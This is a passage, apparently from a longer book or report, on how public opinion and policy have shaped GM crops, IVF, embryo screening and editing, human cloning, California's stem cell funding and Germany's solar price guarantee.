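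The two groups agreed about the uncertainty but disagreed about the benefits. The evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, called the debate innovative but found important flaws, and concluded that outright opposition was probably lower than the forms suggested. There was little sign that campaigners had coordinated the responses, since the organisers checked 200 comments and only 3 repeated the same text. But people who return a form on GM crops are still not typical of the public. For example, 22% of the forms came from South-west England, which has 8% of the population.

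The control groups' views fell between those on the returned forms and those in the survey. The groups wanted a delay, whereas most people who returned forms wanted a permanent ban, and they were readier to see benefits, especially in medicine. As they learned more over the two weeks, they became more worried about the risks. This counts against some scientists' assumption that opposition comes from ignorance, though spending two weeks reading about almost any controversy may make people see more danger in it.

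In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the government accepted one GM crop in principle, a maize for cattle feed that belonged to the German company Bayer. No GM crop yet had every approval it needed for commercial planting (Hansard, 2004). Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out* quotes Beckett's promise to oppose the growing of GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU if farmers managed them as in the government's field trials. Those trials had found fewer weeds and insects in the GM beet and rape fields than in ordinary ones, and more in the GM maize fields.

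The decisions about particular crops therefore followed the trials more closely than the debate. The debate's influence is easier to see in the conditions on the maize. Beckett wanted rules to keep it apart from other crops, and compensation for any farmer whose harvest it contaminated. People had complained most about contamination, which 95% of the forms mentioned as a risk. Three weeks later Bayer gave up the maize. Bayer CropScience (2004) welcomed the government's view that the crop was safe but said the conditions made it uneconomic. CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* reports that the government then expected no GM crops in Britain for the "foreseeable future".

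### The Swiss vote

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops in a binding vote on 27 November 2005. The moratorium won 55.7% of the vote and a majority in every canton, on a turnout of 42%. The government and both houses of parliament had advised against it.

The moratorium, which voters had approved for five years, allowed research, and the government spent 12 million francs on a programme to study GM plants while it was in force. In 2012 the programme's scientists concluded that the plants posed no particular danger to health or the environment. Parliament, which had already extended the moratorium in 2010, extended it again anyway. It has done so several more times since, most recently until the end of 2030, when the moratorium will have lasted 25 years.

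Evidence of danger therefore can't explain why the Swiss moratorium on growing GM crops has lasted. Farmers like being able to sell all Swiss produce as GM-free, and most GM varieties on the market suit large fields of soya or cotton better than small Swiss farms. With so little to gain, few politicians wanted to reopen the argument.

### What people said and what they bought

People show less hostility to GM food in shopping experiments than in polls, much as voters and shoppers differed over cage-free eggs. For *Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (2004), the economists Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux had 97 people in Grenoble bid their own money for biscuits. About 35% refused the GM biscuits at any price, 42% would take them if they were cheap enough, and 23% did not mind. French polls at the time showed large majorities against GM food.

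John Knight and colleagues at the University of Otago ran roadside stalls in six countries, selling fruit labelled as organic, ordinary or "spray-free GM". When the fruit labelled GM cost 15% less than the ordinary fruit and the organic cost 15% more, the GM option made up more than a third of sales in Sweden and Germany. All the fruit was in fact ordinary, and the researchers told customers this afterwards. The GM label also advertised a benefit, no spraying, that most GM foods did not offer.

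The supermarkets may still have judged their customers correctly, because a product that most people would buy at a discount can be a bad one to stock. If even a tenth of the people who refused GM biscuits at any price had changed shops, a chain would have lost more than it saved.

The largest gap between words and behaviour is in animal feed. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all soya is GM. Europeans eat pork, chicken and cheese from animals raised on it, with no label telling them so. It would be unfair to call this consent, but it does show what farmers and governments will accept when the alternative is expensive, because Europe cannot easily grow that much protein itself. Swiss importers have avoided GM feed since about 2008, at a higher price. In Germany, retailers again acted when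 shoppers could see the difference. Producers there can put a voluntary "Ohne GenTechnik" ("without genetic engineering") seal on food from animals given GM-free feed, and shops use it widely on milk, eggs and poultry, according to the *Greenpeace supermarket check* from VLOG, the trade body that runs the seal.

### The cost of refusal

Most European shoppers have lost little, because ordinary seed is a close substitute for GM seed. The harm to research was greater. An EU survey of companies and institutes in 2003 found that 39% had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years, and applications for field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

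Strict rules also favoured the kind of company the public trusted least. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) puts the cost of developing a GM crop under EU rules at several tens of millions of euros, which in effect limits the market to large multinationals. University groups and small breeders, who might have developed different crops, could rarely afford an approval. In "GM Nation?", 93% of those who returned forms agreed that profit drove GM technology more than the public interest did.

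The dispute over whether European opposition to GM crops has harmed poorer countries is more serious. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by an average of 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, with larger gains in developing countries. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe. A British parliamentary committee later argued that EU rules were keeping safe products from the developing world, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Select Committee report on GM crops endorses Council recommendation*. But African governments had their own reasons for caution, and South Africa has grown GM maize since the late 1990s while exporting food to Europe. Farmers in Burkina Faso adopted GM cotton but later abandoned it because the fibres were too short.

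The best-known case is Golden Rice, which has added genes for beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the rice in 2000. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in introducing it. Their estimate depends on the rice having been ready, and for much of that time it was not. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover have pointed out that the first version contained too little beta-carotene and that some later lines yielded less than the rice farmers already grew. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but a court withdrew the permit in 2024 after farmers and activists petitioned against it. Opposition to the rice has probably led to deaths, but the number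 is very uncertain, and breeding problems caused some of the delay.

### The EU law on gene editing

Newer methods such as CRISPR change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the existing GM law. Breeders and many scientists wanted them exempted, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed a separate law for plants made with these "new genomic techniques".

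The EU law on plants obtained by new genomic techniques was adopted on 17 June 2026 and has been in force since 16 July, but applies only from 17 July 2028. According to the European Commission, the old GM rules cover these plants until then, while officials write the detailed procedures. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories. Category 1 plants have only limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and are exempt from most GM rules. Their seed bags must be labelled, but food made from them need not be. All other plants obtained with these techniques fall into category 2, which keeps the risk assessments, food labels and national opt-outs.

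Polls give little sign that the public asked for this. Eko's *Poll* (2025) reports a YouGov poll for a campaign group in which 82% of Danes wanted the EU to keep its strict rules, although the question mentioned food safety and the right to choose. VLOG's *German Minister of Agriculture should advocate for labelling of New GMOs* (2025) reports a German survey for the GM-free trade body in which 79% wanted their minister to press for labels on the food. AgNavigator's *Public 'largely supportive' of new genomic techniques in ag* (2025) describes a survey by Bayer's investment arm in which 56% of people worldwide felt positive about such techniques in farming. Each result roughly matched what the sponsor wanted. The results are compatible, though, because a person can welcome drought-resistant wheat and still want it labelled.

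Public preference lost most clearly on labels. Parliament voted in 2024 to require them on food, then gave them up in a deal with national governments in December 2025. So many people wrote to Parliament's president asking for labels that officials published a standard reply, the European Parliament's *Labelling of products derived from new genomic techniques (NGTs)* (2026). Farm organisations and seed companies had lobbied for the looser rules for years. In ISAAA's *27 EU Agri-food Value Chain Partners Sign Joint Position Paper* (2025), 27 trade bodies rejected compulsory labels as costly and hard to enforce. AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) calls the result a model that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long sought. Governments also had their own reasons, including drought and competition from countries with looser rules.

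The decision was still close. Six countries voted against the law in April and three, including Germany, abstained (Council of the European Union, 2026). The countries in favour had 66.59% of the EU's population, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NTGs*, and needed 65%. If Sweden or Portugal had abstained, the law would have failed.

The older opposition also influenced the text of the law. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide, the two traits that Monsanto sold in 1996, cannot enter category 1 however small the genetic change. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Industry and farm groups did more than public opinion to get the law passed, but its exceptions follow the public's old objections quite closely.

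Some retailers tried to keep their power to refuse gene-edited products. In May 2026 the supermarket group Rewe, the drugstore chain dm and several organic food companies asked members of the European Parliament to restore labels and tracing, in a letter headed *New Genomic Techniques* (2026). Aldi's two German companies have promised not to sell gene-edited products, according to VLOG's *Greenpeace Check*. Keeping that promise will be harder than removing GM soya was in 1999. Most of the edits are so small that standard tests cannot distinguish them from natural mutations, so from 2028 a supermarket that wants to avoid category 1 plants will have to trace its products back through its suppliers, using seed labels and a public database.

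## Embryos: from IVF to selection and gene editing

Public opinion has changed much faster about in vitro fertilisation (IVF) than about genetically modified food, which many Europeans still dislike three decades after it reached their shops. In IVF, doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them in a laboratory dish and place an embryo in the womb a few days later. The British physiologist Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported in 1969 that they had fertilised human eggs outside the body. In a Harris poll that year, most Americans thought making babies this way would be against God's will.

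Senior scientists and officials were wary too. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards and his partner, the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe. Its reviewers wanted more experiments on monkeys first, disliked the pair's appearances in the press, and thought infertility a minor problem in an overpopulated world. In the United States, an editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association called for a moratorium in 1972. From 1975, federal rules barred federal funding for IVF research unless an ethics board had reviewed it. The board found such research acceptable in 1979, but the government let the board lapse the next year, so no project could qualify for funding.

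Edwards and Steptoe carried on with private money, much of it from one American donor, Lillian Lincoln Howell. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in Oldham, near Manchester, on 25 July 1978. In a Gallup poll taken within weeks of the birth, about 60% of Americans favoured the procedure, and just over half said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child.

Some of the apparent change may come from the wording of the two polls, since one asked about God's will and the other about an infertile couple. But the birth of a healthy baby also weakened the main medical objection, that the method might produce damaged children. By 2023 IVF accounted for 2.6% of US births, or about 96,000 babies, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

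On the whole, the public had less effect on IVF than IVF had on the public. Scientists and officials, not voters, made the early refusals, and the work was cheap enough for a single donor to replace the missing funding. Opponents had a chance to block the first American clinic, in Norfolk, Virginia, because it needed a state certificate. Anti-abortion groups spoke against it at a public hearing in 1979, but the state approved it a few months later, and the first American IVF baby was born at the end of 1981. Hanson counts IVF among the technologies that early debate harmed, but this history is evidence of, at most, a delay of a few years.

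People who already rely on a technology can also defend it. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful-death law, and several clinics stopped treating patients. Within three weeks the state legislature, which had banned nearly all abortions, passed a law to protect the clinics.

### Licences in Britain and clinics in America

The British public and its representatives had more influence over the rules for IVF than over whether it was introduced. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority and a ban on growing embryos for research beyond 14 days. At about that age a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock accepted that people could argue for other limits, but she wanted a number that anyone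 could check.

In February 1985 the British House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, which failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. Scientists and patients then campaigned for five years, arguing that research would help couples avoid passing on serious diseases. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research under licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has since licensed every IVF clinic in the UK. It forbids clinics to choose a baby's sex for social reasons and allows them to test embryos only for conditions it has approved.

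For decades the 14-day limit barely constrained researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos to 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Many scientists soon wanted to change it, and in 2024 the HFEA proposed extending it to 28 days, which would need Parliament's approval.

The United States has no such authority. A 1992 law requires clinics to report their success rates, and professional societies issue guidelines, but clinics may let parents choose their child's sex. Congress has mainly used its control of public money. Since 1996 it has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, though privately funded research may continue. The ban later led Californians to vote for state funding for stem cell research.

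However, American rules are sometimes stricter than British ones. Women with faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, can pass on severe diseases. Mitochondrial replacement therapy moves the mother's main DNA into a donor's egg, which has healthy mitochondria. Britain's House of Commons approved it by 382 to 128 in 2015, after public consultation, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after the treatment. In the United States, a paragraph in the annual budget law stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, including one created by mitochondrial replacement. Britain's licensing system let politicians approve the treatment under conditions, while Congress has renewed its ban each year.

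### Choosing embryos by score

Since about 1990, clinics have been able to test embryos for diseases caused by a single gene. Newer tests try to predict traits that depend on thousands of genes, such as height, intelligence or the risk of heart disease. To make a polygenic ("many-gene") score, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each genetic variant raises or lowers the trait on average. An embryo's score is the sum

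S = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and b is that variant's estimated effect.

If a couple has n embryos and picks the one with the highest score, the average gain over picking at random is roughly

gain = e(n) × σ × √(R²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, and R² is the share of its variation that the score explains. The term e(n) is how many standard deviations the highest of n random draws lies above the average. The formula divides by 2 because the scores of one couple's embryos have only about half the variance of scores among unrelated people.

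For IQ, σ is 15. With five embryos, e(n) is 1.16, so a score that explains 5% of the variation gives a gain of about 2.8 IQ points, and one that explains 16% gives about 4.9. Both gains are small compared with the usual differences between siblings. The true gain would be smaller still, because the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth. Scores also predict less well for people of non-European ancestry, since most of the DNA studies used Europeans.

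American companies already sell genetic scores for choosing embryos. Genomic Prediction began in 2019, and Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus Genomics followed. In June 2025 Nucleus announced a $5,999 service that covered intelligence, baldness and left-handedness as well as diseases. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* calls it marketing that tramples over legitimate science. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by such scores, but a national rule is hard to enforce when patients can send data abroad. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients were requesting their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight.

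Polls on embryo screening give very different impressions. A US survey published in *Science* in 2023 asked people whether they would screen embryos to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 college. Laboratory Equipment's *Survey* reports that 38% would, and that 28% would edit an embryo's genes for the same purpose. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, puts the figures at 43% and about a third. It also reports that 58% had no moral objection to screening and 41% had none to editing. EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) reports on a poll of 1,100 Americans for a conservative think tank that wants tighter rules. Four in five had at least some concerns about the future of screening, and only a small minority wanted to use it.

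Part of the gap probably comes from how the questions are framed. Parents who hear about a specific benefit to their child have a reason to say yes, while people asked about concerns are prompted to think of some. People can also have concerns about screening and still use it, so widespread unease may do little to reduce sales in a country where it is legal.

### He Jiankui's experiment

With selection, a couple can only choose among the embryos they have. Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the couple did not need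 the edit to have a healthy child. The edit also failed to copy the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV.

He Jiankui's motives are unusually well documented. In the project's ethics statement, his team wrote that they hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive global race to apply gene editing, and predicted that their work would surpass IVF, for which Edwards had won a Nobel Prize in 2010. He had returned from the United States under a government programme to recruit scientists who could strengthen Chinese research. He also ran a gene-sequencing company and, according to Science magazine, discussed a fertility clinic for medical tourists on the island of Hainan. A Chinese court concluded that he had acted for fame and profit, though the authorities had an interest in blaming one man's ambition.

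He told the Associated Press that "society will decide what to do next". By then the twins had been born, so society could decide only about later children. Some scientists had known of his plans. *How to stop rogue gene-editing of human embryos?* (Belluck, 2019) describes how Matthew Porteus, a geneticist at Stanford, privately spent about 40 minutes telling He not to go ahead, but He did so anyway.

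Public disapproval came within hours. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a letter calling the experiment crazy, and the government ordered He to stop. In March 2019, 18 researchers, including two of the scientists who developed CRISPR, called for a moratorium on germline editing in pregnancies. That December the court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

Chinese guidelines had forbidden such experiments since 2003, but nobody could go to prison for breaking them. In 2021, China amended its criminal law to ban implanting an edited or cloned human embryo, with a sentence of up to seven years in serious cases. Majority opinion probably didn't drive this change, since more than 60% of respondents in a Chinese survey shortly before He's announcement supported gene editing to treat or prevent disease. Scientists' anger and the government's embarrassment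 at an international scandal explain the new law better.

### The companies that want to edit embryos

Nobody has announced a pregnancy with an edited embryo since He's experiments, but American investors have become interested. The best-funded company is Preventive, which the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington launched in 2025 with $30 million. Fortune (2025) names two investors: Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, husband of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. The Independent lists Altman as a backer too. Preventive says it will first study whether editing can be safe, and it has reportedly considered testing in the United Arab Emirates.

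The headline of Kleeman (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Cathy Tie on embryo editing: *"There is no way to stop this"*. Her own record does less to support this determinist view. She co-founded Manhattan Genomics in 2025, and it stopped work within months. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company that promoted genes for height and intelligence, closed late that year. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group critical of germline editing, republished a report attributing the closures to money problems and internal conflict. In March 2026 Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and only on research for now.

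The companies face technical problems as well as legal ones. Scientists usually inject CRISPR into an egg at about the time of fertilisation. CRISPR may cut the wrong part of the DNA or edit only some of the embryo's cells, which produces a mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it may miss errors in the rest. Newer methods that change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands make fewer mistakes, but testing may still miss them.

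Editing is also rarely the only option, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Screening fails only when every embryo inherits the disease, so a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen US births a year. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist and entrepreneur Max Berry said that germline modification was therefore useful only for enhancement. Yet intelligence depends on so many genes that existing methods could not safely change enough of them to make much difference.

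In May 2025 the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. According to Undark, they estimated that studying the risks properly would take much longer than ten years. Their members include companies that use gene editing to treat existing patients, and these companies have a commercial reason to support restraint, because another scandal over edited babies could hurt their business.

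The American ban is also not very secure, because it expires unless Congress renews it each year. It began in 2015 as a paragraph of roughly 100 words in a spending bill. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Patents are a second barrier, since the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on CRISPR and its written licences prohibit editing the human germline. An American company would find it hard to avoid the steps that the FDA and the institute control, but they have no control over a clinic abroad that is willing to ignore them.

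Supporters of gene editing argue that the public already agrees with them. Armstrong showed poll results from the Pew Research Center when he announced that he wanted to invest. In Pew's 2020 survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of those countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, even though any treatment would depend on that research. Armstrong could fairly cite the approval of treatment as sympathy for sick children, but not as clear consent to the research he wanted to fund.

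### What people would use and what they would allow

*Human Enhancement Technologies* (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an experiment that measured personal demand and preferred regulation separately. The researchers surveyed 5,556 American adults in October 2025. Each read a description of one imaginary technology for their own use. The researchers chose its features at random, so differences between the answers show the effect of each feature.

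| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Younger-looking skin, resistance to respiratory infections, or better memory and concentration |
| Method | An implant, gene editing that children do not inherit, or gene editing that they do |
| Purpose | Restoring a normal ability, or going beyond it |
| Side effects | A 1% chance of mild, temporary harm or of severe, lasting harm |

About 53% said they would adopt the technology (58% for the health version and 48% for the cosmetic one). Describing the same technology as going beyond normal ability, instead of restoring it, reduced adoption by 5.5 percentage points, about as much as changing the possible harm from a rash to something like brain damage. Gene editing did not put people off, even when their children would inherit the change. Among those who read about health or mental performance, about 28% said they would refuse the technology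 whatever the benefit.

People were much less willing to ban the technology for others than to refuse it themselves. Across the whole sample, about 6% wanted to ban the technology they had read about, about 44% chose strict regulation and 32% chose moderate regulation. Even among those who would never use it, only about 13% wanted a ban. Would-be adopters were the least strict group, so the share of them who favoured strict regulation was probably below 44%, although Immordino and colleagues write in their summary that most of them favour it.

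The scale also makes this demand for regulation look stronger than it was. "Strict" meant that the technology was legal but subject to clinical trials, ethical oversight and long-term monitoring, much as new medicines already are. So respondents mostly wanted these technologies to be regulated roughly like new medicines.

Higher demand did not always go with a preference for less regulation. Respondents had the most ethical concerns about improving memory and concentration, yet wanted this regulated the least, about one point less on an eleven-point scale than the skin treatment. They were also more willing to subsidise it. Many of their concerns were about unfair access, which a subsidy could reduce but a ban would not.

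The experiment is only indirect evidence about embryos, who cannot consent, because the respondents were considering their own bodies and made no real purchase. They wanted only slightly more oversight for inheritable editing. If they feel the same way about embryos, the American ban is stricter than most of the public wants, and it survives more because of cautious legislators and scientists than because of majority opinion.

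### Human cloning

Public opposition to human cloning has been much clearer. In July 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. When they announced the birth in 1997, people immediately asked whether someone would clone a human. In 2001, 88% of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans would be morally wrong. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning. The US House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not, because its members disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research.

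There is no credible evidence that anyone has produced a cloned baby. A company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 but offered no proof. Meanwhile the technique kept improving. Companies now clone pet dogs and polo ponies, scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos for stem cell research in 2013, and a Shanghai laboratory announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Human reproductive cloning is therefore a stronger case of restraint than nuclear power in Austria, because the restraint has held for almost thirty years in every country, including those without a ban.

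Safety is part of what holds back human cloning. In the successful part of the Shanghai project, the scientists placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogates and got two healthy monkeys. No respectable doctor would accept that failure rate in women. But breeders accept heavy losses in animals when the result is valuable enough, so the danger stops human cloning only because people will not treat women and babies the same way.

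Barnett and colleagues reply that a clone would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and they are largely right. A copy of a brilliant physicist would need some 25 years to grow up, would have a different life and might not choose physics. For most infertile couples, donated eggs or sperm are a good substitute for cloning. Cloning is therefore weak evidence about whether people could hold back from a technology that would make a country richer or stronger within a few years.

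No one is known to have cloned a human, which counts against the idea that prestige will always drive somebody to be first. The first person to do it would be famous at once, without waiting for the child to grow up. But scientists want admiration from other scientists, who can withhold it. He Jiankui hoped to surpass a Nobel Prize winner but went to prison. Anyone thinking of cloning a child can expect a similar reception.

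Enhancement by embryo editing would also be slow to produce benefits, which makes restraint easier for now. But if it ever worked well, the delay could make waiting riskier. A child edited in 2030 would start work around 2050, and a country that waited until then to judge the results would be a generation behind countries that had started in 2030.

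## Paying for a chosen direction: California's stem cell votes and German solar power

Congress has restrained American embryo research mainly by refusing to fund it. Voters and governments can also steer technology by funding the kind they want. Competing technologies stay legal, but the funding gives researchers and investors a reason to switch.

Directed technical change is the economic theory that firms direct research to the technologies with the highest expected profits, including subsidies. Suppose a carmaker can afford one of two projects, each costing €60 million. A better petrol engine has a 50% chance of success and would earn €200 million, so its expected profit is €40 million (half of 200, minus 60). A better battery has a 30% chance of success and would earn €250 million, so its expected profit is €15 million. The firm chooses the engine. A €30 million subsidy would raise the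 battery's expected profit to €45 million and reverse the choice. A larger market could also reverse it. If a government guaranteed enough sales to double the battery's earnings, the battery's expected profit would be €90 million.

Now suppose a successful engine would also cause €80 million of pollution damage. The expected damage is €40 million, which cancels the engine's profit, but the carmaker does not pay for the damage, so it still chooses the engine. In *Distorted Innovation*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) argues that markets can favour the socially worse technology in this way. In his model, scientists choose between two technologies that can partly replace each other, and move between them until neither pays better. Unpriced harm is one reason too many scientists end up working on the worse technology. Another is a high markup, the margin between a product's price and its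 cost, which he thinks draws medical research towards curing disease late and away from preventing it. He adds that scientists can also distort research by preferring topics that are better for their reputations.

Fairly small harms can justify a large change of direction. If the two technologies have equal markups and only one is harmful, the model gives

best ratio ÷ market ratio = (1 − τ)^k

Each ratio compares the level of the harmful technology with that of the harmless one. τ is the harm as a share of the benefit from advancing the harmful technology, and k measures how strongly research responds to incentives. Acemoglu derives a k of about 5.7 from the patents of 3,412 firms in the car industry. He sets τ at 0.13, counting only climate damage within the United States. With these values, the best ratio of dirty to clean technology is about 0.44 times the ratio the market produces. He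 warns that such estimates are very uncertain.

There is better evidence that research follows the market. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that a 1% larger market for a type of drug was associated with about 4% more new drugs of that type. Amy Finkelstein found that when American policy enlarged the market for certain vaccines, clinical trials of those vaccines became 2.5 times as likely, but patents did not increase. A guaranteed market may therefore be better at getting existing knowledge into use than at producing new knowledge. California paid for research and Germany guaranteed a market, so the two cases test different halves of the theory.

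### California's votes

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into almost any type of cell. Obtaining them usually destroys the embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. California Healthline's *California Residents Approve Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research* reported that the federal government spent about $25 million a year under these limits.

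Proposition 71, on the California ballot in November 2004, offered about twelve times as much. It authorised $3 billion in state bonds over ten years and created an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), to distribute the money. It won by 59% to 41% (Knight, 2004, *California Says 'Yes' to Stem-Cell Research*).

Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign and later became CIRM's first chairman. According to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 14, Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*, the campaign raised $24.3 million, including $3.15 million from Klein and almost $4 million from the venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Ann. Beliefnet (2004) reported that Bill Gates and wealthy parents of sick children also gave money. Catholic and anti-abortion groups campaigned against the measure with far less money.

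The money may have changed some votes. The Associated Press's *Stem cell bond issue has narrow lead in poll* (2004) reported 46% support for the measure and 39% opposition three weeks before the election. If undecided voters had split the same way, it would have won with about 54%. But Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger endorsed it after that poll, which could also explain why it won by more.

In 2020 Klein returned with Proposition 14, which would provide another $5.5 billion in state funding. The original reason for that funding had gone, because President Barack Obama had lifted most of the federal limits in 2009. KQED's *Californians approve Prop 14 continuing funding for stem cell research* notes that most prominent newspapers advised voting no. Supporters raised $19.7 million, including $8.1 million from Klein, while the opposing committee raised $1,350. The measure still won only 51.1%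 of the vote, the narrowest win among that year's twelve ballot measures, so voters were evidently able to resist a one-sided campaign.

Voters have less control over which directions they can choose from. In November 2026, Californians approved Proposition 38, an $8.4 billion bond for research on the immune system, by 54% to 46%. Half the money will go to a single institute that meets certain conditions. Zinshteyn (2026), in *Voters approve Prop. 38, a billionaire-backed measure for health research*, reports that only one institute in the state currently qualifies, and that its main funder, the billionaire Gary Michelson, wrote the measure and was the campaign's largest donor. In return, Californians will pay at least 20% less for drugs developed directly with this money, and the state will receive 10% of the revenue, according to Daily Bruin's *Prop 38 passes, authorizing $8.4B bond for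 immunology and immunotherapy research* (2026).

Private funding is hardly more democratic. The economist Dani Rodrik points out in *Private or public* that the top 5% of American venture capital investors account for half the money raised, and the public has no vote on what they fund.

### Where the research moved

The 2001 limits slowed American research for a time. In a 2012 study, Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that American work on human embryonic stem cells fell 35% to 40% below its expected level. It began to recover in 2004, mainly at leading universities and through collaboration with foreign scientists. Lawsuits prevented CIRM from selling its long-term bonds until 2007, so its money can't have started the recovery.

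California's money probably changed where later research happened. In 2015, Hillary Alberta, Aaron Levine and colleagues compared several states' programmes and linked state funding to growth in California's and Connecticut's publications on embryonic stem cells. CIRM also helped pay for a dozen research buildings, which give scientists a reason to stay, though some would have worked in California anyway.

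In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells, and researchers did the same with human cells in 2007. Scientists could then do much of their work without embryos. CIRM also supported the new methods and later funded more gene therapy. Voters had approved the money to get around a restriction on embryonic stem cell research, but much of it went to other kinds of medicine.

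### Promises and treatments

In 2004 the campaign told voters that the research could help people in about half of Californian families. Capitol Weekly's *CIRM gets first approval of a one-and-done gene therapy* reports that in March 2026 the FDA approved Kresladi, the first therapy that CIRM counts as a product of its funding. It treats LAD-I, a severe immune disorder, and could benefit perhaps several hundred people worldwide. Doctors repair a faulty gene in the patient's own blood-forming stem cells, so the treatment needs no embryos. With interest, CIRM will cost taxpayers an estimated $12 billion.

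The 2020 campaign had already credited CIRM with two approved treatments for blood cancers. CIRM had supported some of the earlier research, and pharmaceutical companies had taken both drugs through the final trials. Whether the treatments count as CIRM's achievements depends on how much credit an early funder deserves.

It would be unfair to treat $12 billion as the cost of one therapy, because CIRM has supported 119 clinical trials and spent most of its money on other work. It spent only $5.9 million on the Kresladi trial, in which all nine children were alive a year after treatment, according to CIRM's *First therapy funded by California taxpayer dollars is approved* (2026). However, a New Jersey company developed the therapy, and three of the nine children received it in London or Madrid, so it might have reached patients without California's support.

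A treatment can also succeed in trials and still have no company to sell it. Donald Kohn, who ran the Kresladi trial in Los Angeles, worked with British doctors on a gene therapy for another inherited immune disorder, and CIRM paid part of the cost. In 2021 the team reported that the therapy had restored the immune systems of 48 of 50 children. But nobody had guaranteed to buy it, and the company that held the licence had already begun to withdraw because so few children are born with the disease. The company later returned the rights.

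### Germany's guaranteed price

In 2000 the German parliament guaranteed buyers for solar electricity, which was then far too expensive to compete. Under the Renewable Energy Sources Act, grid companies had to buy it for 20 years at 50.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Owners who installed panels later got a lower guaranteed price, which put pressure on manufacturers to cut costs. The grid companies passed the extra cost on to electricity users as a surcharge.

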